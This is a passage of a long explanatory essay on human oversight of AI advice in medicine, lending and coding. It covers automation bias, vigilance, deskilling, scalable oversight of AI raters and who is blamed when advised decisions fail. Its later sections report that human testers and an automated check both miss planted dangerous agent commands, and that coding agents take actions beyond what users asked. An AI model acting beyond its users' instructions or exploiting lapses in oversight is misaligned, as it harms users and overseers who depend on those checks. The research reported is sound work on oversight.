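A stricter system also leaves more of the dangerous cases unmarked, and missing marks misled the readers in Taib and colleagues' study. The researchers advised developers to keep missed cancers to a minimum because readers could dismiss false marks, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. But marks slow readers down. Median reading time rose from 25 seconds for cases with no marks to 34 seconds for cases with four or more. With a given model, lowering the threshold for marking reduces missed cancers but adds marks, so only a better model can reduce both.

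A doctor writing a prescription may not be looking for drug interactions at all, so a missing alert leaves her where she would have been without the software. But a radiologist reading a mammogram is already searching the image, and a missing mark may make her stop sooner.

### Why rare mistakes go unnoticed

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for as it becomes rarer. Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School made this point about breast screening in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), estimating that around 0.4 percent of women screened have cancer. If software missed one in eight of those cancers, a reader would encounter a cancer the software had missed about once in every 2,000 women. In Taib and colleagues' test, such cases made up nearly one in four.

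The same applies to wrong advice in general. If a system is right 99 percent of the time, a doctor who carefully checks 100 answers has a 37 percent chance of finding no mistakes (0.99 to the power of 100). Each check takes effort, and she may go weeks without finding a mistake, so she also gets little practice at recognising them. Checking less would even be sensible by the effort calculation for the mazes, unless a mistake would be very harmful.

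Less checking doesn't necessarily make the team worse. Suppose a system that advises doctors is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, and the doctors catch seven of the mistakes, leaving three. If a better system is wrong in only one case out of 100 and doctors catch a tenth of its mistakes, an average of 0.9 remain per 100 cases. Patients are better off with the second system, even though the doctors' checks now do very little. The danger is that the system gets worse without anyone noticing, for example after a software update or at a hospital with different patients. If it became wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and doctors still caught only a tenth of the mistakes, nine would remain.

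Most experiments cannot show how vigilance changes over months, because they last about an hour and include many mistakes in the advice. They may also make people more watchful than they would be at work, though a radiologist may care more about a real patient than a test case.

One way to keep people checking is to add cases with known mistakes. Airport security does this by adding images of imaginary weapons to X-rays of real bags and telling the screeners afterwards. A hospital could add four test cases with wrong advice to every 100 real ones. If the system is wrong 1 percent of the time, this would raise the share of wrong advice doctors see from 1 percent to almost 5 percent, and each test case could come with immediate feedback. However, doctors would spend time on patients who do not exist, and they might reject more correct advice, as with cognitive forcing. The hospital would also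 need to make sure that no test case ended up in a real patient's record.

Making users feel accountable for their own decisions might also help. Dratsch suggests this in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, along with showing users probabilities and teaching them how the system reaches its conclusions, but his experiment did not test any of these.

### Can feedback teach people when to trust the system?

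Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that the 2024 meta-analysis is too pessimistic about synergy because people in most of its experiments had no chance to learn. They reviewed all 74 of its papers and found only ten in which participants were given the correct answers during the main task. The typical experiment had a single session with 30 cases and no practice.

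The table shows their estimates of how the team did compared with the better of the person and the AI, again in Hedges' g. Each bracket gives a 95 percent credible interval, the range that has a 95 percent probability of containing the true value under their model.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| Results with explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

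Feedback made the clearest difference when the AI gave explanations, and no detectable difference in experiments without them. Berger and colleagues think people need feedback to learn how to judge the AI's reliability from its explanations. For example, someone who sees the AI give vague reasons whenever it is wrong can start to distrust vague reasons.

None of the 74 papers varied feedback within an experiment, so something else about the feedback experiments may explain the difference. Only 24 results combined feedback with explanations, and Berger and colleagues' list shows that they come from four of the ten papers. In one of these, by Bansal and colleagues, the AI and people were about equally accurate, which makes synergy easier to achieve with or without feedback. Explanations did not improve overall accuracy in that study, even with feedback.

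Berger and colleagues reran their analysis with each feature recorded in the original meta-analysis, and the differences kept the same direction. This rules out any one of those features as a simple explanation, but several together, or features that nobody recorded, could still explain the differences. Berger and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

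They also analysed three datasets case by case. Participants learned to side with a more accurate AI only when they had informative signals about it. Li and colleagues found that immediate feedback reduced the drift in people's confidence. Together, these findings make it plausible that feedback helps on some tasks.

The doctors in Vinas and colleagues' study had feedback on all 60 patients and learned very little from it. But their feedback was harder to interpret than the correct label for a picture, which shows directly whether the AI was wrong. A doctor who gives a drug and sees the patient recover doesn't know whether the patient would have recovered anyway. Berger and colleagues expect learning to fail when feedback is noisy or late, and much of the feedback in medicine, courts and lending is both.

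For decisions of that kind, a hospital could give its doctors a monthly table of recovery rates by label and treatment. Such a table would have shown the doctors in Vinas and colleagues' study that about 70 percent of treated patients recovered under both labels. For the useless drug, it would also have shown that untreated patients recovered at the same rate. A fair comparison is harder with real patients, because doctors treat some people for being sicker and the hospital would have to allow for that.

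### Does routine use wear down skill?

People can catch a system's mistakes only while they can still do the task themselves. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for finding growths in the bowel. After the introduction, the date of an examination determined whether endoscopists used AI. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

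| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without using it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, using it | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of six percentage points in examinations without AI is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. Endoscopists may have come to rely on the software to mark growths, and searched less carefully when it was off.

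But this was an observational comparison between two periods, and other things changed. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the later period, up from 795, so busier endoscopists may have had less time for each patient. The patients could also have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture.

The detection rate with AI, in the bottom row of the table, is another reason to doubt that lost skill is the whole explanation. In randomized trials, doctors find more adenomas with such software than without it. If the endoscopists had lost only their unassisted skill, their detection rate with AI should have been higher than the old rate of 28.4 percent. It was lower, which suggests either that the patients had fewer adenomas or that something made detection worse both with and without AI.

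Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have lost a habit of attention, which they might soon recover. A better test would randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI for several months, then have them all examine similar patients without it. Continuing these examinations for a few weeks would show whether any loss was temporary.

Regular work without the system might preserve skill, and it would also supply the records of unaided judgement that a hospital needs for deferral. However, the patients examined this way would go without a useful aid. Practice on recorded cases with known answers would avoid this problem, but watching a recording does not give practice in handling the instrument.

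Trainees may never acquire the skill at all. Medical students deferred to wrong AI advice more than experienced doctors did, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In an editorial that AuntMinnie describes, the radiologist Paola Clauser calls for particular care in preparing young radiologists and for research on how automation bias affects learning. A hospital could have trainees read a set number of cases alone before they see any advice, though nobody yet knows how many cases that would take.

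## What can a person add when the system is the better judge?

Maintaining doctors' ability to work alone helps patients only if the doctors' checks improve the final decisions. When a system is much more accurate than a doctor, the doctor is wrong in most of their disagreements, and each time she overrides the system in one of those cases, she replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

On a yes-or-no question, let *a* be the share of advice that is right, *c* the share of wrong advice the person overrides and *r* the share of right advice she overrides. Her overrides gain (1 − *a*) × *c* correct answers per case and lose *a* × *r*, so they raise accuracy only if

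*c* ÷ *r* > *a* ÷ (1 − *a*).

Suppose a doctor reviews a system's advice on questions with two possible answers. If the system is right 80 percent of the time, she improves on its accuracy only if she is more than four times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice. At 90 percent she must be more than nine times as likely, and at 99 percent more than 99 times. If she overrides half of the 99 percent system's mistakes, she must reject fewer than about one in 200 of its right recommendations. With more than two possible answers, improving on the system is harder because she also has to find the right one.

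### The case for letting the system decide alone

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and former White House adviser, with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They claim that having people correct an AI's errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance" (quoted in Medical Economics). They expect AI to be ready to work alone in some parts of medicine by 2030. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary for clinicians from epocrates, lists the five tasks they mean: taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing by the guidelines and managing chronic disease. Emanuel and his coauthors leave out radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors.

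Some of the evidence compares AI with doctors working without it. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the right diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 complex cases, while doctors did so in 15.9 percent of a subset of those cases. In 159 simulated consultations, a Google system prescribed appropriate treatment in 90 percent of cases and primary care doctors in 37 percent. These comparisons don't test whether a doctor supervising either system would make its results worse.

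Measuring what a doctor adds requires testing the same system both alone and with a doctor. In one trial, GPT-4 alone did much better than doctors with ordinary access to it, but the gap nearly closed when Everett and colleagues gave doctors a defined role. A study in Science, described in TechTarget's *AI outperforms docs on clinical reasoning, but not ready for solo work*, also suggests that less is lost by adding a doctor. On five written cases about managing patients, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.9 percentage points higher than doctors using GPT-4 and 41 points higher than GPT-4 alone, so the doctors did about as well as the model they were using. Their lower scores were due more to the older model than to their own interference.

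Emanuel and Baker-Butler offer stronger evidence in a reply that Wachter published on his blog in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026). In Zeltzer's study of 461 real visits, an AI questioned patients in an online chat and recommended treatment. Doctors then saw the patients and could read the AI's recommendations, but their recommendations were worse than the AI's. The doctors may not have read the advice, so ignoring it may explain some of the difference. Whatever the cause, a hospital that puts a doctor in charge will still get the worse recommendations.

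Better recommendations may not benefit patients. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* compares the AI studies to decades of hospital quality programmes, which often improved the steps they measured without improving care. It gives the Kenyan trial as a recent example. One of the essay's four authors is chief executive of an AI clinic company, and another is an investor in that company and in OpenAI. These financial interests are a reason to check the essay's selection of studies, but they don't make the studies wrong.

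### Reasons to keep the person

Only some of the reasons for keeping a person involved would disappear if the system became accurate enough. Those reasons call for different work from the person than the ones that would remain.

| Reason | Does it concern accuracy? | What the person would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| The person knows facts the system lacks | Yes | Supply those facts, or override the advice when they matter |
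| The cases may change | Yes | Compare a sample of decisions with what happened afterwards |
| The decision depends on values | Mostly no | Say what matters most, or choose between the options |
| People affected should be able to dispute a decision | Partly | Reconsider disputed cases, with the power to change the result |
| Someone must be able to stop the system | Not in any single case | Watch for serious failures, with the authority to switch it off |

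Missing information may be the only reason for a person to look at every case, and how much is missing depends on who talks to the patient. Wachter, a physician, accepts that AI often does better than doctors once someone has collected the facts. He doubts that patients can supply those facts themselves, because they usually don't know which ones matter. He cites an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately from laypeople's descriptions than from prepared cases.

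Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the laypeople in that study were passing on somebody else's symptoms. If the case described the worst headache of the patient's life, a layperson might type "a bad headache", but a real sufferer probably wouldn't. They also cite a test with actors as patients, in which expert physicians rated how well the main complaint was drawn out. Google's system was rated favourably in 97 percent of cases, and doctors were in 50 percent. For medication history, the figures were 68 and 45 percent. Wachter now agrees that AI will eventually solve this problem. A system that asked the woman with pneumonia whether she had stopped any of her medicines would probably have learned about the nosebleeds.

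Values are a more durable reason to involve a person. In the Google DeepMind paper *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out that people are by definition more accurate than any AI on questions about what people want. In medicine, though, the person whose wishes count is usually the patient. It is her choice how much risk of a stroke to accept in return for fewer bleeds, and a doctor can guess her preference wrongly, just as an AI can. This argument therefore supports involving the patient, but it supports involving the doctor only so far as patients need help working out what they want, or would rather get that help from a human.

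Wachter thinks doctors would still have something to add. According to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, he compares them to doormen, who also took in parcels, fed pets and listened to complaints. Expensive buildings still employ doormen, even though automatic doors seemed to doom the job. Doctors likewise break bad news and help people make decisions. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that, unlike keeping a doorman, keeping a less accurate doctor in charge might lead to deaths. Both views can be right if the system makes the diagnosis and the doctor still talks with the patient.

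People can also handle disputes and emergencies without approving each decision. Ana, who was refused a loan, needs someone who will look at her new bank statement and can reverse the refusal. That person might see one case in fifty. Someone also has to be able to stop the system, because it can repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it. This requires records of outcomes and staff who can still do the work without the system.

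Jain and colleagues write that if AI alone consistently beats human-AI teams, there is little reason to keep people in most decisions. This is true almost by definition if accuracy is all that matters. But it does not address disputes or the power to stop the system, and their paper also gives values and trust as reasons to keep people involved.

### Judging the AI's own work

The same problem comes up when people judge an AI's answers. Companies that build language models pay people, called raters, to say which answers are correct or better, and use the ratings to train and test the models. As the models improve, they write answers that raters can't easily check. Researchers are looking for ways to help raters, and they call this work scalable oversight or amplified oversight.

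A second model can help by writing a critique. Suppose a 300-line program has a mistake in line 212. A rater working alone may have to read the whole program, but if a critique identifies a possible division by zero in line 212, she can check that line in a minute. She can check a false critique just as quickly. However, she may stop looking once she has dealt with the critique, as radiologists may when software leaves a mammogram unmarked. If a persuasive explanation comes with the answer, she might also always defer, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns, and then her rating would add nothing.

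In 2018, researchers proposed a method called debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a human rater picks one. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose.

Early experiments gave mixed results. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with a model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. In 2023 and 2024, judges who watched a debate did better than judges who heard one adviser. The single adviser was a weak baseline, though, because the experimenters had assigned it the wrong answer half the time, so always deferring to it would have been no better than tossing a coin. CriticGPT, a 2024 model that wrote critiques, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

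In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' data. They found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have done well by answering the questions they already knew and copying the model's answers to the rest. This produces synergy, but it depends on people knowing things the model doesn't, so it would stop working as models learned more.

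### Confirmation bias in the raters

Recchia and colleagues chose questions on subjects most people would know little about: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In their first study, 192 online participants each answered four two-option questions, giving a first answer before chatting with a language model and a final answer afterwards. The model's own answers, recorded beforehand, were right on three of each person's four questions. Half the participants also read an argument for each option before the chat.

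Participants were right 55 percent of the time before the chat and 71 percent after it, still below the model's 75 percent. They reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, but the overall scores imply that they missed about 100 of the 576 that it had got right. They were therefore only about twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one. Matching a model that is right 75 percent of the time requires a factor of three. In 20 of the 72 corrected cases, the model had switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation, so participants deserve slightly less credit for those corrections.

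Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs repeating. Overall, these participants scored 73 percent, compared with 69 percent for the others, and the planned test showed no significant benefit from the arguments.

The second study gave people more time and let them search the web. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For every question, participants:

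1. said how likely each answer was;
2. read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, knowing that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time";
3. gave their probabilities again;
4. researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using other AI;
5. gave final probabilities.

Half of the participants also received a list of questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Participants with the list were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for those without it and 75 percent for GPT-4. The lists may just have been poor, since experts thought only about 40 percent of the suggestions would help a beginner.

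After the research, participants on average became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. Paying later participants a bonus of 15 dollars per correct answer did not prevent it.

One of the Lojban questions suggests how this can happen. Participants had to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed by one word, and GPT-4's explanation began by translating their shared opening. Anyone who looked up that opening would have found GPT-4's translation correct, but this would not have helped them choose between the options. More generally, if a claim would be true in 95 percent of right explanations and 90 percent of wrong ones, confirming it should raise a person's confidence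 that the explanation is right from 75 percent to only about 76 percent. Someone who confirms five such claims may feel far more confident than that.

The participants' research was of some use, since they moved towards GPT-4's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right. But ten other people, who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer, were also right 73 percent of the time, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main study. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but people who could reach 73 percent by themselves gained almost nothing from an adviser that was right 75 percent of the time. This suggests that they made little use of their own research once they had seen its answer.

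Recchia and colleagues propose that researchers compare any new method with simply showing people the AI's honest answer and reasons, and with always accepting that answer. They also propose testing whether more time helps or harms people who start with a wrong belief, and whether a method still works with harder questions and stronger models. Hiding the AI's answer may not prevent the bias, because a rater can often guess what a capable model would say.

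### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues found a way for human raters to contribute when an AI is more accurate than they are. The raters judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. An AI rater with a search engine was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 75.1 percent for individual people and 80.6 percent for the majority vote of several people.

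The researchers used deferral, in which the AI leaves the cases it is least confident about to people. The AI decided 1,638 sentences, and people decided the 280 on which its confidence was 62 percent or lower. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time and the people's majority vote was right 71.3 percent of the time. Deferral therefore gave about 30 more correct ratings and raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. The gain is small because people decided only a seventh of the sentences, and it may be slightly too high because the researchers chose the cutoff using the same sentences.

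They then tested nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. The best one showed the AI's search results and the passages it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. When the AI was right, this raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent. When the AI was wrong, they scored 64.0 percent, compared with 61.5 percent without help, a difference that may be due to chance. Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86 percent when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Showing arguments for both answers made no detectable difference, perhaps because there was so much to read.

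This fits Recchia and colleagues' results. Their participants saw a conclusion and then looked for evidence, while Jain and colleagues' raters saw evidence and had to reach a conclusion. The tasks and models differed too much for a direct comparison, but a designer can easily try leaving out the conclusion.

The team's accuracy rose to 91.3 percent when it used majority votes from raters who saw the evidence. Practice probably explains part of this gain, because many of those raters had done the task before. In a later round, individual raters without help had improved from 75.1 to 82.7 percent on all the sentences, and the team reached 90.3 percent when raters saw no evidence. By then the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Help that works for beginners may therefore need to be withdrawn later.

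All these scores also depend on an answer key, which Jain and colleagues got from especially careful human raters. They expect such keys to become harder to produce as models improve. Once nobody can reliably say which of two ratings is right, a company can't measure whether its raters add anything.

### What is approval worth when people nearly always give it?

A coding agent is a program that writes and runs code by itself. Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked the user's permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of these requests, and uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention. By August 2026, users accepted 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

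A user who approves most requests may still be checking them carefully. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and the user refuses 300. If the 300 include all ten dangerous requests, every approved request is safe. If they include only one, nine dangerous requests remain among the 9,700 approved, a rate only slightly lower than before the user checked. To find out which case is closer to the truth, somebody has to plant dangerous requests and count how many of them users refuse.

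Anthropic had a research company test how well 1,053 paid testers reviewed requests to run commands. In each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. An automated check that uses a model to review each command blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). The testers caught only six that the check missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, much like the loss of vigilance in other work where mistakes are rare.

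A company published these figures about its own product to explain why it was making the automated check the default for many users. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they had no code of their own to lose. But ordinary users may not be much more careful, since 62 percent have switched off the requests or told the agent not to ask again about a certain kind of command.

Users could make up for one weakness of the automated check, which is that it has to infer what they meant. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had asked for, the check let 17 percent through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up some proposed changes may not want it to overwrite the project's history.

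People do seem to use this knowledge when the question is about their goals. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39 percent of those plans. Some rejections may reflect taste rather than mistakes in the plan, and Anthropic did not plant faulty plans to see how many people would notice. Still, a user is well placed to judge a plan when asked about it once, whereas asking her about the hundredth command mostly produces another approval. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes themselves, which makes sense if such reviews are rare enough for people to do them carefully.

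## Who is to blame when an advised decision goes wrong?

A person who approves hundreds of recommendations will eventually approve a harmful one. Suppose the system that checks the 74-year-old woman's medicines recommends a full dose of apixaban because her kidney test from eight months ago was normal. A test from this morning shows that her kidneys are now too weak for a full dose, but the hospital copies laboratory results into the system only at night, and the screen does not show the date of the test the system used. The doctor, who has about a minute for each patient, approves the dose, and four days later the woman has a serious bleed.

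Asking who is responsible for the bleed can mean four different things:

- *Who caused it?* The doctor's approval, the nightly copying and the missing date all helped cause the bleed, because it would probably not have happened without any one of them. The same is true of the recommendation, although software cannot deserve blame.
- *Who had authority?* The doctor could have prescribed a lower dose. She could not change what the screen showed or how often results arrived.
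- *Who is accountable?* Someone has to explain what happened and deal with the consequences. The doctor and the hospital both owe the patient an explanation, even if neither did anything wrong.
- *Who deserves blame?* People deserve blame only if they failed to do something that they could and should have done.

| | Doctor | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had authority over | The prescription | The choice of system, the copying of results, the doctor's workload | What the screen shows |
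| Has to explain | Why she approved the dose | Why the new result arrived too late | Why the screen left out the date |
| Deserves blame if | She could easily have found the new result | It knew about the delay, or should have | It knew that doctors need the date, or should have |

A doctor who prescribes a dangerous drug without looking at that morning's laboratory result has neglected an easy check if one click would have opened it. If she would have had to phone the laboratory about each of her forty patients, nobody could reasonably have expected her to check. She signed the same prescription in both cases, so her signature alone cannot show whether she deserves blame.

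### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can do harm for which nobody can justly be responsible. His argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives.
2. An ordinary machine comes with a description of what it will do, which gives the operator control. The operator is responsible when the machine works as described, and the manufacturer when it does not. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
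3. A machine that keeps learning changes its own rules while in use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. Nobody therefore has enough control over such a machine to be responsible for what it does.

One of Matthias's examples resembles decision support. A program looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images, in places that have no senior pathologist. In a footnote, he considers having an expert check every diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but he dismisses this "trivial solution" because nobody would need the program where an expert was available. Many hospitals give such software to experts, however, so his argument applies to decision support only if checking the diagnosis gives the expert little real control.

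In the case of the woman's bleed, the argument fails at the third step because the software did not learn anything new. Anyone who knew that results arrived at night could have predicted that it would sometimes use an old test.

Now suppose that all the test results were up to date, but a machine-learned model still recommended the wrong dose, for reasons nobody can find. Neither the developer nor the doctor could have predicted this mistake. But if earlier trials of the model showed that it gets the dose wrong for five patients in 1,000, the hospital knew the risk of using it and has to justify that choice. If doctors without the model get the dose wrong for ten patients in 1,000, the choice may have been a good one, and perhaps nobody deserves blame for the bleed, just as nobody may deserve blame for a known side effect of a useful drug.

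Matthias accepts that society sometimes knowingly adopts a risky technology for its benefits, and that taxes and insurance can spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. His argument is strongest for a system that changes so quickly that last month's error rate is a poor guide to this month's. Most systems in this field change only when someone updates them, and a hospital that never measured the error rate cannot use ignorance as an excuse.

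Designers, employers and users can therefore remain answerable for their own choices even when nobody could have predicted the mistake. In practice, though, each can blame the others. The developer can say the hospital chose the nightly copying, the hospital can say the doctor signed, and the doctor can say the screen was misleading. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, distinguishes legal liability, clinicians' duties, the hospital's oversight and the vendor's obligations, and finds all four poorly defined. It mentions 12 missed diagnoses of blood clots in the lung for which the division of responsibility remained unclear.

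In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), Matthias said that closing the gap means tackling large companies such as Google and Apple. *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era* proposes clearer duties for each party, a system for investigating accidents, and insurance or a fund to compensate patients. A fund could pay the woman without anyone proving fault. But a fund alone would give nobody a reason to add the date to the screen, so the investigation matters too.

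### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) gives that name to people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming them protects the system's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

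Her first example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level in an important tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error.

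Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the designers had left out the display, and the managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with a clogged pipe and had told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Regulators had paid too little attention to how plants maintained their valves. The operators had less control over these conditions than the designers, managers or regulators did.

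The doctor could end up in the same position. The entry "prescriber did not check kidney function" in an incident report would be true, but it would leave out the nightly copying and the missing date. If the hospital responds by retraining her, the next doctor will see the same screen and may make the same mistake.

The idea does not excuse everyone who works with a computer. If the screen had shown the date in large type and the doctor had ignored it, she would deserve much of the blame. *Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption* reports a Welsh survey in which some respondents worried that clinicians might blame AI for their own mistakes. Deciding whether someone is a moral crumple zone therefore requires finding out what she knew and what she could have done.

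Matthias writes about whom people can fairly blame, and Elish about whom they actually blame. Both can be right about the same accident. If nobody deserves blame for a dosing error, the doctor may still be blamed because her name is on the prescription.

Many doctors seem to expect clinicians to be held responsible for harm involving AI. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38 percent said the clinician alone would be responsible, and nobody said the developer alone would be. In a survey of European radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 percent expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility, and another 41 percent favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

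### Answering for someone else's decision

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 American workers about the AI systems they used. It defines authority as issuing the important decision, and accountability as having to justify it, explain it or bear its consequences. Six doctors used AI as an assistant and kept both authority and accountability. Five bank employees used systems that approved or refused loans, and had to explain those decisions to customers. The other five worked with systems that directed work, for example by scheduling shifts, or that made recommendations everyone expected them to follow.

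If Ana's bank worked like those in the interviews, the employee who told her about the refusal would have to defend a decision he had not made. Lee and colleagues call this "accountability-authority asymmetry" and argue that it changes what people need from a system. A doctor who makes the decision needs help checking the advice, whereas a bank employee who only explains a decision needs reasons and alternatives to pass on to the customer, such as the smaller loan the bank would approve.

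The third group shows how people can lose authority in practice while formally keeping it. A doctor may be free to change a recommended dose, but if her colleagues question her only when she departs from the recommendation, she has less authority than the rules give her. The interviews cannot show how common this is, because 16 volunteers are too few. The people in each role also came mainly from one field, so some differences between the roles may instead be differences between medicine, banking and management.

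The mismatch is especially dangerous in military targeting, where software can propose targets from sensor and intelligence data and an officer decides whether to attack. In a 2019 position paper on artificial intelligence in armed conflict, the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the laws of war apply to people, who remain accountable for violations. Under the US Defense Department's 2020 ethical principles for AI, its personnel likewise remain responsible for how they use AI. But these rules cannot by themselves give an officer enough time or information to judge a target. If software proposes 60 targets in an hour, an officer working alone has one minute for each. If an attack then kills civilians because of a data error she could not have found in that minute, blaming only her would ignore the commanders who set the pace and the officials who approved the software.

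### People blame themselves more beside an AI

In four experiments, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people held an employee more responsible for a shared mistake when the employee worked with an AI than with another person. The opposite might be expected, since people often protect themselves by blaming others and could have blamed the software. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either a human colleague or an AI. The team made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and the story didn't show which of the two had caused it. Participants then rated the employee's responsibility from 0 to 100, with some imagining they were the employee and others judging someone else.

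| Experiment | Participants | Whose responsibility | Beside a human | Beside an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: discrimination | 302 | Their own | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| 2: serious harm | 602 in both parts | Someone else's | 51.4 | 65.6 |
| 2: minor harm | | Someone else's | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| 3: irresponsible lending | 296 | Their own | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| 4: discrimination | 601 in both parts | Their own | 45.3 | 55.6 |
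| 4: discrimination | | Someone else's | 55.1 | 64.1 |

Participants held the employee 7 to 14 points more responsible when the employee worked with an AI than with a human. In the fourth experiment, participants judged themselves about nine points more leniently than they judged others, but this did not cancel the effect of the AI. Those who imagined working with an AI took about as much responsibility as other participants assigned to an employee working with a human.

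Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy. An AI works within limits that people set, so the employee seems to be the one who could have acted differently. This explanation is less certain than the effect, because the second experiment varied the teammate and the harm but not the AI's autonomy. The researchers did not preregister the experiments. The participants also had no real job to lose, whereas a loan officer facing dismissal might be quicker to blame the software.

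Still, the doctor who approved the apixaban may well feel guilty about a test result she had no practical way of seeing. Feeling guilty is poor evidence that she did something wrong, and an investigation that considered only her apology would miss the causes the hospital could fix.

### Hospitals get blamed too

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, asked people, most of them in Britain, how they would react to a hospital after a patient came to harm. The 299 participants in the first study held the hospital least responsible when a doctor had acted alone (an average rating of 4.67), more when a doctor had worked with AI (5.10) and most when AI had acted alone (5.80). The difference between the lowest and highest averages was about 0.7 standard deviations.

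The second study had 602 participants and compared three ways for a doctor and an AI to work together.

| Who was involved | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of complaining | Likelihood of legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Both, "autonomous" | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| Both, "sequential" | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Both, "interactive" | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Doctor alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

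Only interactive work clearly reduced the hospital's responsibility and the likelihood of a complaint compared with AI alone. Legal action was also less likely, but that difference may be due to chance (p = 0.068). Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science, where some of the researchers work, describes the helpful kind of involvement as a doctor reviewing, interpreting and validating the AI's recommendations.

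This gives a hospital a reason to involve its doctors more closely, which could benefit patients. But the participants judged the collaboration from a description, so a hospital might get some of the same protection from a form stating that the doctor "reviewed and validated" each recommendation, even if she had only a minute to do it. Participants rated only the hospital, so the results do not show whether such a form would increase the blame on the doctor.

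### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees

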